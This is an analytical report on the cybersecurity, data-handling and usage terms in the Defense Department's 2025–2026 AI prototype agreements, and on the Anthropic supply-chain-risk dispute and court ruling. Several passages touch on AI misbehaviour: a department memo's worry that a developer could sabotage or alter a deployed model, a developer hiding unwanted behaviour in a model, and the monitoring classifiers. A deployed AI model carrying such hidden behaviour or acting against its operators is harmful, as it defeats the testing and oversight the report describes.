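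The account of the agreements below relies on The Intercept's reporting, not on their text. The two articles don't quote any provision on cybersecurity standards, CUI, incident reporting or the return of government data, but that isn't evidence that the agreements lack such provisions. The reporters were interested in how closely the companies work with the military, and a requirement to follow NIST SP 800-171 would have added little to that story. The provisions could also be in the redacted passages.

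There is some reason to think the agreements contain security clauses, because 32 CFR parts 2002 and 236 require terms on controlled unclassified information (CUI) and incident reporting when a company holds such information. CDAO's agreements officer is unlikely to have ignored both in four agreements of this size. But we can't infer from this the details that vary most in published OT agreements, such as who can approve alternatives to the standard or whether noncitizens can work on the project.

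### Information moves in both directions

All four agreements have a section on information sharing. Under that section, the companies may receive data sets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on operational missions and threats, and "DoD plans and strategies for future AI adoption", according to The Intercept.

The test data sets may be the hardest of these to protect. A useful one would contain realistic tasks, perhaps with the correct answers, so it could reveal what the military wants AI to do. The results would reveal where the models fail. Much of this could be CUI. A company's researchers would want it on the computers where they develop and test their models, which may be outside any system the department has authorized. Once a researcher copies the tasks there, only the agreement's CUI and cybersecurity terms protect them.

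Anthropic said its work would include "working prototypes fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning it would train an existing model further on military data. As with Textron Systems' LASSO terms, an ordinary duty to return the government's files wouldn't clearly determine what happens to a model trained on them. The four AI agreements may well address this, since everyone involved knew the work might include training, but no public text shows how.

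The companies agreed to share information too, by briefing the department on the performance of their frontier models, likely future applications and trends in the technology. Google also agreed to brief it on how US adversaries use AI. The Intercept reports that the briefings would take place in both classified and unclassified settings. The clearance rules for companies and staff apply to the classified briefings, whatever else the agreement contains.

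Some of what the companies disclose in these briefings would be valuable to their competitors, such as an unreleased model's test results. The DFARS protections for incident reports wouldn't cover the briefings, so they need their own confidentiality terms. A developer probably cares about those terms as much as the department cares about protecting CUI.

The agreements also provide for "risk forecasting" by the companies, so that new models don't take the department by surprise. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and she wanted independent assessments instead. Her objection is a good one if the department uses the forecasts in place of its own testing. But a developer is often the only party that knows much about a model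 before its release, so it makes sense to ask for the forecasts as well.

### GenAI.mil and Impact Level 5

The department's most widely used AI service is GenAI.mil, a website that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial models. It opened in December 2025 with a special version of Google's Gemini. Lopez writes in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that this version is cleared for Impact Level 5, including controlled unclassified information (CUI). About 1.3 million people used the platform in its first five months.

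In February 2026 the department said it would add ChatGPT, according to *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform* (Harper, 2026). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok went live on August 31. OpenAI says its version is a custom product for unclassified work that runs in authorized government cloud infrastructure and has built-in protections for the department's data.

Anthropic's Claude was absent from the launch, as Fortune (2026) noted. The obstacle was Anthropic's refusal to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude, rather than a lack of security approval. Claude received authorization for Impact Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic also has a Top Secret facility clearance, obtained after 18 months of vetting.

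A model can meet the department's technical requirements and still be unavailable because of a contract dispute. A company with a fully authorized cloud service may also have a weak agreement.

It isn't clear whether GenAI.mil operates under the 2025 prototype agreements or under separate purchases, so it's also unclear whether the DFARS clauses apply to it.

The same uncertainty applies to some of Anthropic's earlier work. The court found that the department had used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, through partners' platforms since March 2025. Anthropic names the data company Palantir as one partner and says Claude is built into Palantir's tools on classified networks. If a partner holds a standard contract and the work involves CUI, clause 7012 could pass detailed security duties down to Anthropic, even if Anthropic's own OT agreement had none.

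### OpenAI's agreement, from pilot to classified networks

More is public about OpenAI's agreement than about the other three. It began as a pilot that OpenAI presented mainly as help with administration and cyber defense, and in eight months it became a deployment on classified networks.

| Date | What happened | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| June 16, 2025 | The prototype agreement began | All uses had to fit OpenAI's usage policies |
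| February 6, 2026 | OpenAI and the department signed a form accepting modification P00003 | A text of P00003 that both parties call a draft |
| February 27, 2026 | OpenAI signed a version covering classified networks | A redacted copy |
| February 28, 2026 | OpenAI published a description of the deal | Two paragraphs of contract language |
| March 2, 2026 | OpenAI announced extra limits on surveillance | The added language |
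| May 1, 2026 | The department named OpenAI among the companies for Impact Levels 6 and 7 | No contract text |

At first, OpenAI set the limits on use. It said in June 2025 that every use had to be consistent with its policies, and a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that these prohibited using its services to develop or use weapons. By February 2026, the general rule was that the department could use the system "for all lawful purposes", with specific exceptions.

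The legal form seems to have changed less. The February documents modify the prototype agreement, and neither The Intercept's articles nor OpenAI's account mentions a production agreement or a standard contract. The FAR and DFARS clauses would therefore still not apply automatically, even though soldiers and intelligence analysts could be using the system for real work. Classified deployment brings in the rules on clearances and cloud authorization, so the gap in security requirements is widest for unclassified systems, including OpenAI's ordinary corporate network.

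The February 27 version also includes more detail about personnel. OpenAI will place engineers within the military to help government employees install and use the system. According to The Intercept, the engineers can go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, which run operations in a region or a field such as cyberwarfare.

An engineer in that position could see far more than a test data set. OpenAI says the engineers have clearances, which they would need for classified work anyway. But practical questions remain, such as whether they may take unclassified logs back to the office to fix a fault, and what they may tell colleagues who are improving the commercial version of the same model.

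The same version has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The title could refer to the company's monitoring of how the military uses the model, the department's supervision of the company, or technical performance.

None of the documents that The Intercept received from the xAI and Google agreements has an oversight section. This doesn't show much, because the government hasn't released those companies' agreements for classified networks, so the comparison is between OpenAI's classified deployment and other companies' earlier work. The unreleased documents may contain an oversight section, possibly under another name.

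### Was the released version a draft?

The released text of P00003 lists work on "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models for national security uses with "minimal refusal rates". A refusal is a response in which a model does not carry out a request, usually on safety grounds. OpenAI says it never agreed to this language. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, says the department proposed it in an early draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it.

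The government's account changed several times, as The Intercept describes:

- A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version.
- Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Defense Department needed more time to investigate.
- Trevor Tiedeman, a department official, suggested that it may have been a draft but said he wasn't sure what it was or why the department had released it. He promised a full explanation and then stopped replying.
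- Days later, the lawyer said it "was not the final version" and that the correct document would follow, with no date.

There is decent evidence on each side. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and nothing in the release is marked as a draft. OpenAI and the department also signed a form on February 6 accepting P00003. But the form is separate from the text, so it proves only that they agreed to some version of P00003, not necessarily this one. It is not unusual for a government office to send out the wrong file, and OpenAI's denial is specific and would be easy to disprove if the signed text came out.

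The department's denial is narrower than OpenAI's. Its spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase isn't in any "active" contract with OpenAI. That would be true even if the parties had agreed to it on February 6 and replaced it three weeks later. The February 27 version keeps the heading about testing and refining mission models, but the government redacted the text below it. On balance OpenAI's account seems more likely than not to be right. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which it disclosed in both articles.)

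A refusal rate isn't a security term like those in the DFARS clauses, though Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards on the model. The dispute is still relevant to security because, if the department released the wrong text of P00003, any cybersecurity or personnel provisions in that text may also differ from what the parties signed. The department does not appear to have published a corrected version.

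### The terms OpenAI published

On February 28, the day after signing the classified deal, OpenAI explained it in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company listed three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It said several protections would enforce them.

First, the models run only in the cloud. OpenAI won't put them on "edge devices", which in a military setting could include drones. OpenAI's aim is to keep the models out of autonomous weapons, but the rule also helps security because an enemy can capture a drone or a field computer much more easily than a data center. Second, OpenAI keeps control of its "safety stack", the set of safeguards around the model. These include classifiers, which are programs that check the model's inputs or outputs for prohibited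 uses. Finally, engineers and safety researchers with clearances stay involved after deployment.

The two contract paragraphs that OpenAI quoted are more conditional than the red lines. The ban on letting the system direct autonomous weapons by itself applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Intercept concluded that the deal allows any use the government considers legal. OpenAI had already responded to this kind of criticism, saying that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today so that a later change wouldn't loosen the limits.

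The quoted text only partly supports OpenAI. It cites the department's directive on autonomous weapons by date (January 25, 2023), which suggests the parties meant to fix that version. But it also refers to "applicable DoD directives" on intelligence without dates, and "applicable" more naturally means whichever directives apply at the time. Other parts of the contract may be clearer.

The two paragraphs also omit OpenAI's right to run its own safety systems, which the company describes as "full discretion". They mention only "well-established safety and oversight protocols", without defining them. The right may be in another article, perhaps the redacted one on oversight. I would most want to read this term to judge how effective the published protections are, because the cloud rule and the classifiers provide more of the protection than the promises about lawful use.

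On March 2, after more talks with the department, OpenAI announced additional language on surveillance. The new language states that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the ban extends to personal data that the department buys commercially. It doesn't specify how words like "intentional" and "deliberate" apply to information about Americans that turns up incidentally in large data sets, a question Tech Policy Press raised.

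OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), wouldn't use the services. The company wrote that any such use would need "a new agreement", but its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the requirement on X as "a follow-on modification", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A modification is a smaller step than a new agreement, and the parties had already made several. Poulson notes that OpenAI's agreement with Cyber Command was active at the time. Cyber Command has shared its commander with the NSA, but it is a separate organization, so the agreement doesn't necessarily contradict the assurance.

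None of the published language covers cybersecurity standards, CUI or breach reporting. OpenAI was answering public criticism about surveillance and weapons, so it had little reason to publish those parts.

### How much the company can see

OpenAI claimed that its deal had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. The difference between the two companies' arrangements affects the security of military data as well as the limits on use.

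According to an August 2026 order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic can't directly see how the department uses Claude Gov and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, which is only a contractual limit. A monitoring tool records risk scores for prompts, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic has no access to the scores. The government had earlier argued that Anthropic had backdoor access to its deployed models, but the court found it undisputed that the company has none.

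OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, in part by running and updating classifiers. To do that, its cleared staff presumably need some information about what users ask, or at least about what the classifiers flag. They also need a way to deliver updates to a classified system.

If OpenAI's arrangement works as the company describes, it gives the company a much better chance of noticing misuse. But more people outside the government may also learn about military operations, and each update is a possible route for an attacker who has broken into the company. Anthropic's arrangement exposes less to the company but requires it to trust the customer. An agreement like OpenAI's therefore needs stricter terms on staff access, logs and software updates. These terms may be in the redacted section on oversight.

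### The agreements of May 2026

On May 1, 2026, the department announced agreements to put more companies' AI on its classified networks, at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) listed SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, plus Google, whose deal had become known earlier that week. A July 6 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to the secretary of defense adds Oracle, for a total of eight.

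The department has published very little about the terms. Warren (2026) wrote that it had given no details beyond permission to use the technology for all "lawful operational use". She requested the full text of each agreement and asked whether the terms were identical, whether OpenAI's language had changed since February, and how xAI's separate February deal for classified systems differed from the new agreements. Since a senator had to ask these questions, outsiders can't assume that OpenAI's published terms apply to other companies, even though OpenAI had asked the department to offer them to every AI company.

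One clause from Google's agreement is public. According to the Washington Examiner, it gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", which suggests a different balance from OpenAI's terms. This doesn't strictly conflict with those terms, since a company could run its own safety filters and still have no veto over operations. But a filter that blocks a lawful request comes close to a veto in practice, and it isn't known how Google's agreement handles that case.

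The companies also supply different products and services, so identical security terms wouldn't make much sense. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that it was unclear which products the agreements cover. NVIDIA, for example, sells chips and development tools and releases models that anyone can download. If government staff install such a model themselves, NVIDIA's employees might never need access to classified information. The cloud authorization rules matter most for Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, which run cloud infrastructure. Reflection had not publicly released a model when Warren wrote, and she asked what criteria the department had used to choose the company.

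The department also hasn't made clear whether all eight deals are OT agreements. The answer matters mainly for each company's unclassified systems, where engineers may develop and test the models before they are moved to a classified network.

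## Who writes the security terms, and who can insist on them?

The agreements officer negotiates an OT agreement and signs it for the government, but lacks the authority to drop some of the security terms. Other officials decide who may see classified information and which systems may hold the department's data. The officer has the most freedom over the terms for the company's own unclassified network, which depend largely on what the government asks for and what the company will accept.

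### The people involved

| Person or office | What they decide | Power over security terms |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements officer | The terms the government will sign | Can propose, accept or reject anything the law leaves open, but can't waive a regulation |
| Program office | What the project needs and what data it will use | Can ask for stricter or looser terms, but doesn't sign |
| Department lawyers | Nothing by themselves | Advise the officer on which terms the law requires |
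| Security specialists and information officials | Department-wide cybersecurity rules, and technical advice on each project | Can decide a point only if a rule or the agreement gives it to them |
| Authorizing official | Whether a system may operate with the department's data | Can refuse, whatever the agreement says |
| Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) | Facility clearances, and reviews of cleared companies | Can refuse a clearance, whatever the agreement says |
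| Acquisition policy office | Guidance on prototype and production agreements | Can instruct all officers, but doesn't negotiate each deal |
| Consortium manager | Administration of a group of companies | Passes the government's terms to members |
| Company's lawyers and executives | Whether to accept the terms | Can refuse to sign |

An agreements officer doesn't have to be a contracting officer, according to the Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023). Each part of the department appoints its own officers and chooses their training. An officer who has never handled ordinary contracts may not know the DFARS clauses well enough to notice that one is missing.

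The program office probably has more influence than the table suggests, because it describes the work. If the office says a pilot will use only public documents, the officer has no reason to include CUI terms. The office also chooses the acquisition pathway, and the department's policies for that pathway apply whether the program uses an OT agreement or a standard contract.

Consortia add another layer, because the government signs a base agreement with the group and a management firm often administers it. The Department of Defense advises officers to consider which functions a manager shouldn't perform, such as decisions that only the government should make, and whether the agreement describes those limits clearly. A manager can therefore pass on a security term but shouldn't waive it. If the manager, rather than the government, makes an award to a member, that award isn't an OT agreement,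 so the member's duties depend on which terms the manager includes in it. CDAO apparently didn't use a consortium for the four AI awards, which name individual companies.

A developer that supplies its model through another contractor negotiates with that contractor, not with the officer. As DARPA's course explains, the government has no contractual relationship with a subcontractor. If the prime contractor forgets to pass on a reporting duty, the officer can complain to the prime but usually can't enforce the duty against the developer.

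### What the department tells officers about security

The main guidance is still the July 2023 version of the OT guide, which the office of the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment issued. It runs to about 50 pages. Most of its advice on security is in one short list, inside a section on negotiating terms:

- For classified work, officers must follow 32 CFR part 117 and use DD Form 441, the security agreement between the government and a cleared company.
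- For CUI, they must follow the department's instruction, DoDI 5200.48. They "should" also ensure that the company's internal system complies with NIST SP 800-171.
- They must comply with certain statutory bans, including section 889 and the bans on Kaspersky software and TikTok.
- For national security systems, they must make it possible to exclude suppliers on a restricted list, where the law requires this.
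- The rules for handling controlled information must reach everyone who receives it, including consortium managers and subcontractors.

The list is useful, but it sets no deadline for reporting a cyber incident and doesn't mention 32 CFR part 236, which requires reporting within 72 hours. An officer could follow every item and still sign an agreement without that deadline. "Should" is also rather weak for NIST SP 800-171, since part 2002 generally makes that standard mandatory for CUI.

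The guide does help with one open question, which is whether section 889's broader ban, on companies that use certain Chinese equipment, covers OT agreements. In it, the Department of Defense cites its August 2020 memo on applying this ban to prototype agreements. The department's view doesn't bind a court, but it is much better evidence than the wording Textron Systems and GE Aerospace chose for their suppliers. An officer should treat the ban as applicable.

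For early planning, the department suggests involving lawyers, comptrollers, pricing staff, contract administrators and small business representatives, alongside the project manager and the end user. It doesn't name a cybersecurity specialist there. The advice to consult one comes later, as a "best practice" at the end of the security list.

Officers also get a general instruction not to copy old agreements, templates or models, and to assume that a sensible approach is permitted unless a law, regulation or executive order prohibits it. This makes sense for prices and intellectual property, where the best deal varies with the project. It is riskier for security, because a reviewer can more easily overlook a missing reporting clause than a bad price. A checklist would catch the missing clause.

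DARPA's course takes much the same approach. For the two-day course in June 2026, DARPA scheduled an hour on intellectual property, 45 minutes on its sample agreement, and half an hour each on foreign access to technology and on property, but no session on cybersecurity. The instructors may have covered cybersecurity with the sample agreement, since DARPA's model agreements include an article on it. The slides also list clearances among the factors to consider before choosing an agreement, and they include critics' warning that removing rigid rules may also remove safeguards. But DARPA closes by advising officers that there are "no templates or checklists", so they should use good business judgment.

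The policy office could fix the gap with a memo telling every officer to include the 72-hour rule. A department memo of August 2025 similarly updated who may approve OT agreements, according to *OTC Policies and Guidance*, a collection kept by ARPA-H, the government's health research agency.

MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) recommends that any direction beyond the statutes be optional guidance. That would preserve flexibility, which is the main attraction of these agreements. But guidance gives an officer less support than a requirement would when a company objects to a security term and the program office wants to start work.

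### Which terms can the officer trade away?

DARPA's project to build a center for making advanced microelectronics shows which security terms the government tends to give up and which it tends to keep. The center, which has $840 million in government funding, needed to advertise what it could do, so DARPA dropped its usual publication restrictions and now asks only to be kept informed. It kept the restrictions on controlled unclassified information (CUI) and export-controlled information. This was a research agreement, but roughly the same split applies when an officer negotiates a prototype agreement.

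| Term | Officer's freedom | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before publishing ordinary unclassified results | Wide | The CUI and export rules, if they cover the material |
| Security for company systems with no government information | Wide | Mostly what the company will accept |
| CMMC status | Wide | No rule clearly extends the program to OT agreements |
| Security for nonpublic information that isn't CUI | Some | DoDI 8582.01 directs officials to protect it |
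| Security standard for CUI | Very little | 32 CFR part 2002 |
| 72-hour incident report, where part 236 applies | None | 32 CFR part 236 |
| Release of export-controlled data to foreign staff | None | The State and Commerce Departments |
| Authorization for a cloud service | None | DISA and the authorizing official |
| Access to classified information | None | DCSA and 32 CFR part 117 |

The last three limits are more reliable than the two above them. An officer's promise to give a company access to classified files without a clearance has no effect, because DCSA still has to grant the clearance. But if an officer forgets the 72-hour rule, the agreement may take effect without anyone else having to act.

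Small companies may get no chance to bargain over terms, unlike a developer negotiating a $200 million award. DARPA's Advanced Research Concepts program provides up to $300,000 to fund one person for a year under what DARPA calls a negotiation-free agreement. The company has 15 days to sign and return it.

### One reporting deadline, from first draft to signature

Suppose an AI company wants a prototype agreement to adapt its model to schedule aircraft maintenance. The department will supply repair records marked as CUI, and the company's engineers will keep them on company servers. This example applies the real rules to an invented negotiation.

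**The program office describes the data.** The program manager tells the agreements officer that the company will hold CUI. This triggers the CUI rules and, because the records count as covered defense information, part 236. If the manager had called the records only "maintenance data", the officer might not have looked further.

The officer can include known security terms in the solicitation, add them later, or ask companies to propose their own. In this case the officer takes the third option, which is quick and popular with commercial firms. The company's lawyers send the notice term from its ordinary business agreements, which requires the company to report a breach of customer data within five business days of confirming it.

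The main problem is when the reporting period starts, not how many days it lasts. Under part 236, the 72 hours start when the company discovers an incident, even if its harmful effect is only potential. Under the company's version, the period starts only after an investigation. Suppose the security team finds an intruder on Monday, June 1, and takes two weeks to confirm that the intruder copied files. Part 236 would require a report by Thursday, June 4, but under the company's version the reporting period wouldn't start until about June 15.

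| Version | Clock starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Part 236 | Monday, June 1, on discovery | Thursday, June 4 |
| Company's draft | Monday, June 15, on confirmation | Monday, June 22 |

If the investigation never settles whether the intruder took anything, the company's version may never require a report.

A department lawyer points to part 236, and the officer sends back a term with a 72-hour deadline that starts on discovery. The program manager, who wants to begin next month, asks whether five days would be acceptable, but the officer has no authority to agree. Even the head of the contracting activity, who must approve an award of this size, can't waive the regulation as part of that approval.

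The company objects because its lawyers worry that early reports will contain mistakes and reveal trade secrets. The officer can help with both concerns through the agreement, which could explain how the company may correct its first report and limit who in the government sees its confidential information. The two sides could also change the work so that the engineers use the repair records only inside a system the department runs, and nothing protected reaches the company's servers. The reporting rule would then no longer cover most of the company's network, though the engineers would probably find this arrangement less convenient.

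If the company still refuses the 72-hour term, the officer should not sign. Either side can walk away. If they do agree, outsiders may never learn what each side gave up. Congress exempts certain material that companies submit while competing for these awards, including proposals and supporting documents, from freedom of information requests for five years.

If nobody raised security, the agreement could be signed with no deadline, and the parties would be left to argue over whether part 236 applies by itself. An agreements officer has no clause prescription as a reminder, and nobody has to consider security to approve an award of this size. The cloud authorization process might expose a weakness in a hosted service, but it wouldn't cover the company's separate development servers.

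The data could also change after the agreement is signed. If the project starts with public manuals and the department sends CUI six months later, someone has to add the missing term. The Department of Defense advises officers to consider whether the government needs a right to change the agreement on its own, for example to meet critical requirements. Without that right, the government needs the company's consent. The company can ask for something in return, and the officer has less leverage than before the agreement was signed.

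If the repair records weren't covered defense information and the project had no operationally critical role, part 236 wouldn't require the 72-hour term. The officer could then lawfully accept a deadline of five business days, or no deadline.

### Anthropic's refusal

The best-documented negotiation over one of these agreements was about how the military may use a model, not how the company protects government data. It is still useful evidence of bargaining power, because a court has published much of what each side said.

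In fall 2025, the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department wanted Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He defended the limit on weapons by saying that Claude wasn't reliable enough for that use, given how serious a mistake could be. He presented both limits as judgments about the model that Anthropic was well placed to make, and offered to help the department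 move to another supplier if it disagreed.

The department answered that the law already limits the military and that a supplier shouldn't add limits of its own. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later declared that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December to call them in real time if it needed an exception.

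If Michael's account is right, that was a bad arrangement for a military customer, which can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone during an attack. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Anthropic's argument about reliability is also hard to dismiss, since a developer usually knows more about where its model fails than a new customer does. The surveillance limit is more debatable because it rested partly on a view about what the law ought to prohibit, which the department could reasonably say is for Congress to decide.

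### What the refusal says about bargaining power

Anthropic's usage restrictions had been in place for about two years by then, and the department had repeatedly praised Claude. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into any department contract to buy AI services. After that, an agreements officer could hardly have given up the term in negotiations. Amodei and Michael themselves emailed each other draft language from December to early March.

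The department also had alternatives to Anthropic. The Intercept reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI all reached follow-up agreements for classified networks, and OpenAI's included some published exceptions to the lawful-use rule. So the department was willing to negotiate the wording, though evidently not to accept Anthropic's version.

None of this shows whether an AI company could refuse to follow NIST SP 800-171 or to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. Neither side mentioned those duties in its stated reasons, and the government had granted Anthropic's security approvals while the usage restrictions were in force. OpenAI, Google and xAI signed agreements, but that doesn't show that they accepted strict cybersecurity terms.

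Security terms may also be easier to settle. A company rarely has a moral objection to reporting a break-in. It is more likely to object to the cost, the deadline or the government's access to its servers, and those leave more room for compromise. The dispute does suggest that the department can insist on a term, even with a supplier whose product it values, if a senior official has made the term mandatory and other suppliers will sign. The guide says only that officers "should" ensure compliance with NIST SP 800-171, which gives that standard far less backing than Hegseth's order gave the lawful-use term.

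### Does the supply-chain-risk law cover OT agreements?

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services. That afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal determination followed on March 3.

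The determination relied on 10 U.S.C. 3252, which Congress wrote in 2010 to address the risk that an adversary might sabotage a national security system or secretly add unwanted functions to it. National security systems include those used for intelligence, used to command forces or built into weapons. The law lets the secretary exclude a risky supplier from "covered procurement actions" involving these systems.

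It isn't clear that this power extends to OT agreements. The word "procurement" suggests that it doesn't, and the implementing rules are in the DFARS, which doesn't govern OT agreements. The Department of Defense does treat prototype agreements as federal procurements for the purposes of an ethics law, the Procurement Integrity Act, but Congress applied that law to OT agreements in an amendment for fiscal year 2006. The amendment would hardly have been necessary if "procurement" already covered them.

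On the other side, a prototype agreement can put a supplier's technology into the systems Congress wanted to protect, and it would be strange if officials could keep a saboteur out of a standard contract but not out of an OT agreement. The guide's instruction to allow for excluding restricted suppliers suggests the department expects the power to matter for OT agreements. But the instruction includes the words "as required", which leaves the legal question open. An officer can avoid the problem by adding a clause that lets the government exclude such suppliers.

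The department can stop using a company's model under an OT agreement without section 3252, by declining to order more work or, if the terms allow, ending the agreement. On March 5, its chief information officer also told officials to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days, an internal order that didn't depend on the type of agreement. Section 3252 matters more when the department wants to keep a company from working as a subcontractor to another company.

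### The August ruling and the remaining litigation

Anthropic sued on March 9. On March 26, the federal judge in the case issued a preliminary order blocking the government's actions, but wrote that the department didn't have to use Anthropic's products and could move to other providers (Lin, 2026).

In her final ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, on August 27, the judge held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the designation did not meet the requirements of section 3252, because the law is aimed at covert sabotage and Anthropic had openly argued about contract terms. Hegseth had stated that less intrusive measures weren't available, but nothing in the record showed that the department had considered any. The government conceded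 that no statute supported his wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

The government's remaining argument was about trust. Michael had written in a memo that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic has no access to deployed models, and the department and cloud providers test each new model before approving it.

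The underlying security concern is real, since a developer could in theory hide unwanted behavior in a model before delivery, and testing might miss it. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, which supports stronger terms and testing for every AI supplier rather than singling out one. It also didn't help the government's case that on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

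None of the grounds for the ruling depended on whether Anthropic had an OT agreement or a standard contract, so the reach of section 3252 remains unsettled. The ruling should still make it harder for the department to punish a company for negotiating stubbornly, whether over permitted uses or cybersecurity. Before the ruling, trade associations told the court that government contractors feared similar treatment. A company with that fear might accept a security term it can't meet, which wouldn't protect anyone's data.

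The case is not over. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. Its earlier appeal of the March order is on hold in the Ninth Circuit at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit decides a related case about a separate designation under a different statute. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause that designation while it considered the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), and scheduled arguments for May 19. *US judge's forceful rejection of Anthropic risk designation not courts' final word* (Whitford, 2026) described related litigation as still pending the day after the August ruling.

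This probably explains a confusing statement Michael made after the ruling. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported him as saying that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk for the department and its contractors. He may have meant the separate designation, which the August ruling didn't remove. Even if Anthropic wins that case too, the department can still choose another vendor by lawful means, as the trade publication MeriTalk noted. Anthropic's prototype agreement was due to run until July 2027, but the rulings don't oblige the department to give the company any more work.

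## How are negotiated security terms checked and enforced?

If a company breaks a security term in an OT agreement, most of what the government can do depends on the agreement's other terms. The standard clauses on inspection, payment and termination are optional, like those on cybersecurity. Exclusion from future awards and liability for false claims don't depend on the agreement, because they rest on general law.

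| Remedy | Where it comes from | What the agreement has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the company's security | Law for classified work, otherwise mostly the agreement | A right to see the company's systems and security records |
| Withholding a payment | The agreement | A link between the payment and the security term |
| Ending the agreement | Mostly the agreement | A right for the government to end it alone, and rules for its data afterward |
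| Excluding the company from future awards | Government-wide rules | Nothing |
| Liability for false claims | Statute | Nothing, though without a security duty there may be no false statement about one |

### Inspection, payment and termination

In a variation on the earlier example, the company that keeps marked aircraft maintenance records on its own server has an agreement with a 72-hour reporting term. The company finds an intruder but does not report it for two weeks.

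The department may never learn of the breach. DCSA reviews a cleared company's classified program, and 32 CFR part 236 gives investigators access after an incident, but neither lets the department routinely inspect the company's unclassified network. A standard contract would allow such inspections through the assessment clause, DFARS 252.240-7997. An OT agreement needs its own inspection term, and a right to audit financial records does not replace it.

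If the department does find out, the agreement's wording may not allow it to withhold money. The department's notice of OpenAI's award, reproduced by HigherGov, describes a "fixed amount" agreement, under which the department typically pays set sums when the company reaches milestones. If the next milestone is a working scheduling tool and the company delivers one, it has a good claim to the payment despite the late report. The officer can avoid this by making compliance with the security terms a condition of every payment, much as Textron Systems' tailored clauses tie the final payment to the return of ID badges.

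The department can also weaken its position by paying early. Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, it can use its OT authority without regard to the general federal limit on advance payments. Early payment helps a small firm with little cash, but the government can't withhold money it has already paid. To recover it, the government would need a repayment term like the one in DARPA's article on foreign access to technology.

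Who can end an agreement also depends on its wording. Standard contracts let the government end the work on its own but generally don't let the company do so. Defense officials told GAO that some OT agreements let the company withdraw without the government's consent. A company with such an agreement could leave rather than meet a demand for better security. Ending the agreement also doesn't get the maintenance records back unless a duty to return or delete them survives termination.

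The two sides may also disagree about whether the company broke the term. The usual statutory procedure for contract disputes doesn't apply, so the agreement should specify who decides and how the company can appeal.

The roughly $2 million already committed under OpenAI's agreement gives the department little leverage, because withholding all of it would hardly affect a company of that size. The prospect of the remaining $198 million, or of a follow-on production agreement, matters much more, and the department can decline to award more work without a special clause.

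### Exclusion from future awards

The government can also exclude a company from federal awards generally, and it lists excluded companies in the System for Award Management (SAM). According to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Other Transactions Awarded Through Consortiums* (2021), possible reasons for exclusion include unpaid debts to the government and violations of certain federal laws or of national security protocols.

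This power doesn't depend on the OT agreement. Officials other than the agreements officer decide whether to use it, and the company gets a chance to respond. The August 2026 ruling for Anthropic shows that courts will examine both the reasons for such a decision and the process used to reach it. A company that hid a breach would be in a far weaker position than Anthropic was.

Exclusion also works only if officials check the list. The auditors found no department rule requiring consortium members to register in SAM or requiring officers to look them up there before making an award.

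### False claims

The False Claims Act makes a company liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for government money, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The government can recover three times its losses, plus penalties. The act covers requests for payment generally, so a company can be liable for a knowingly false invoice under an OT agreement, just as it can under a standard contract.

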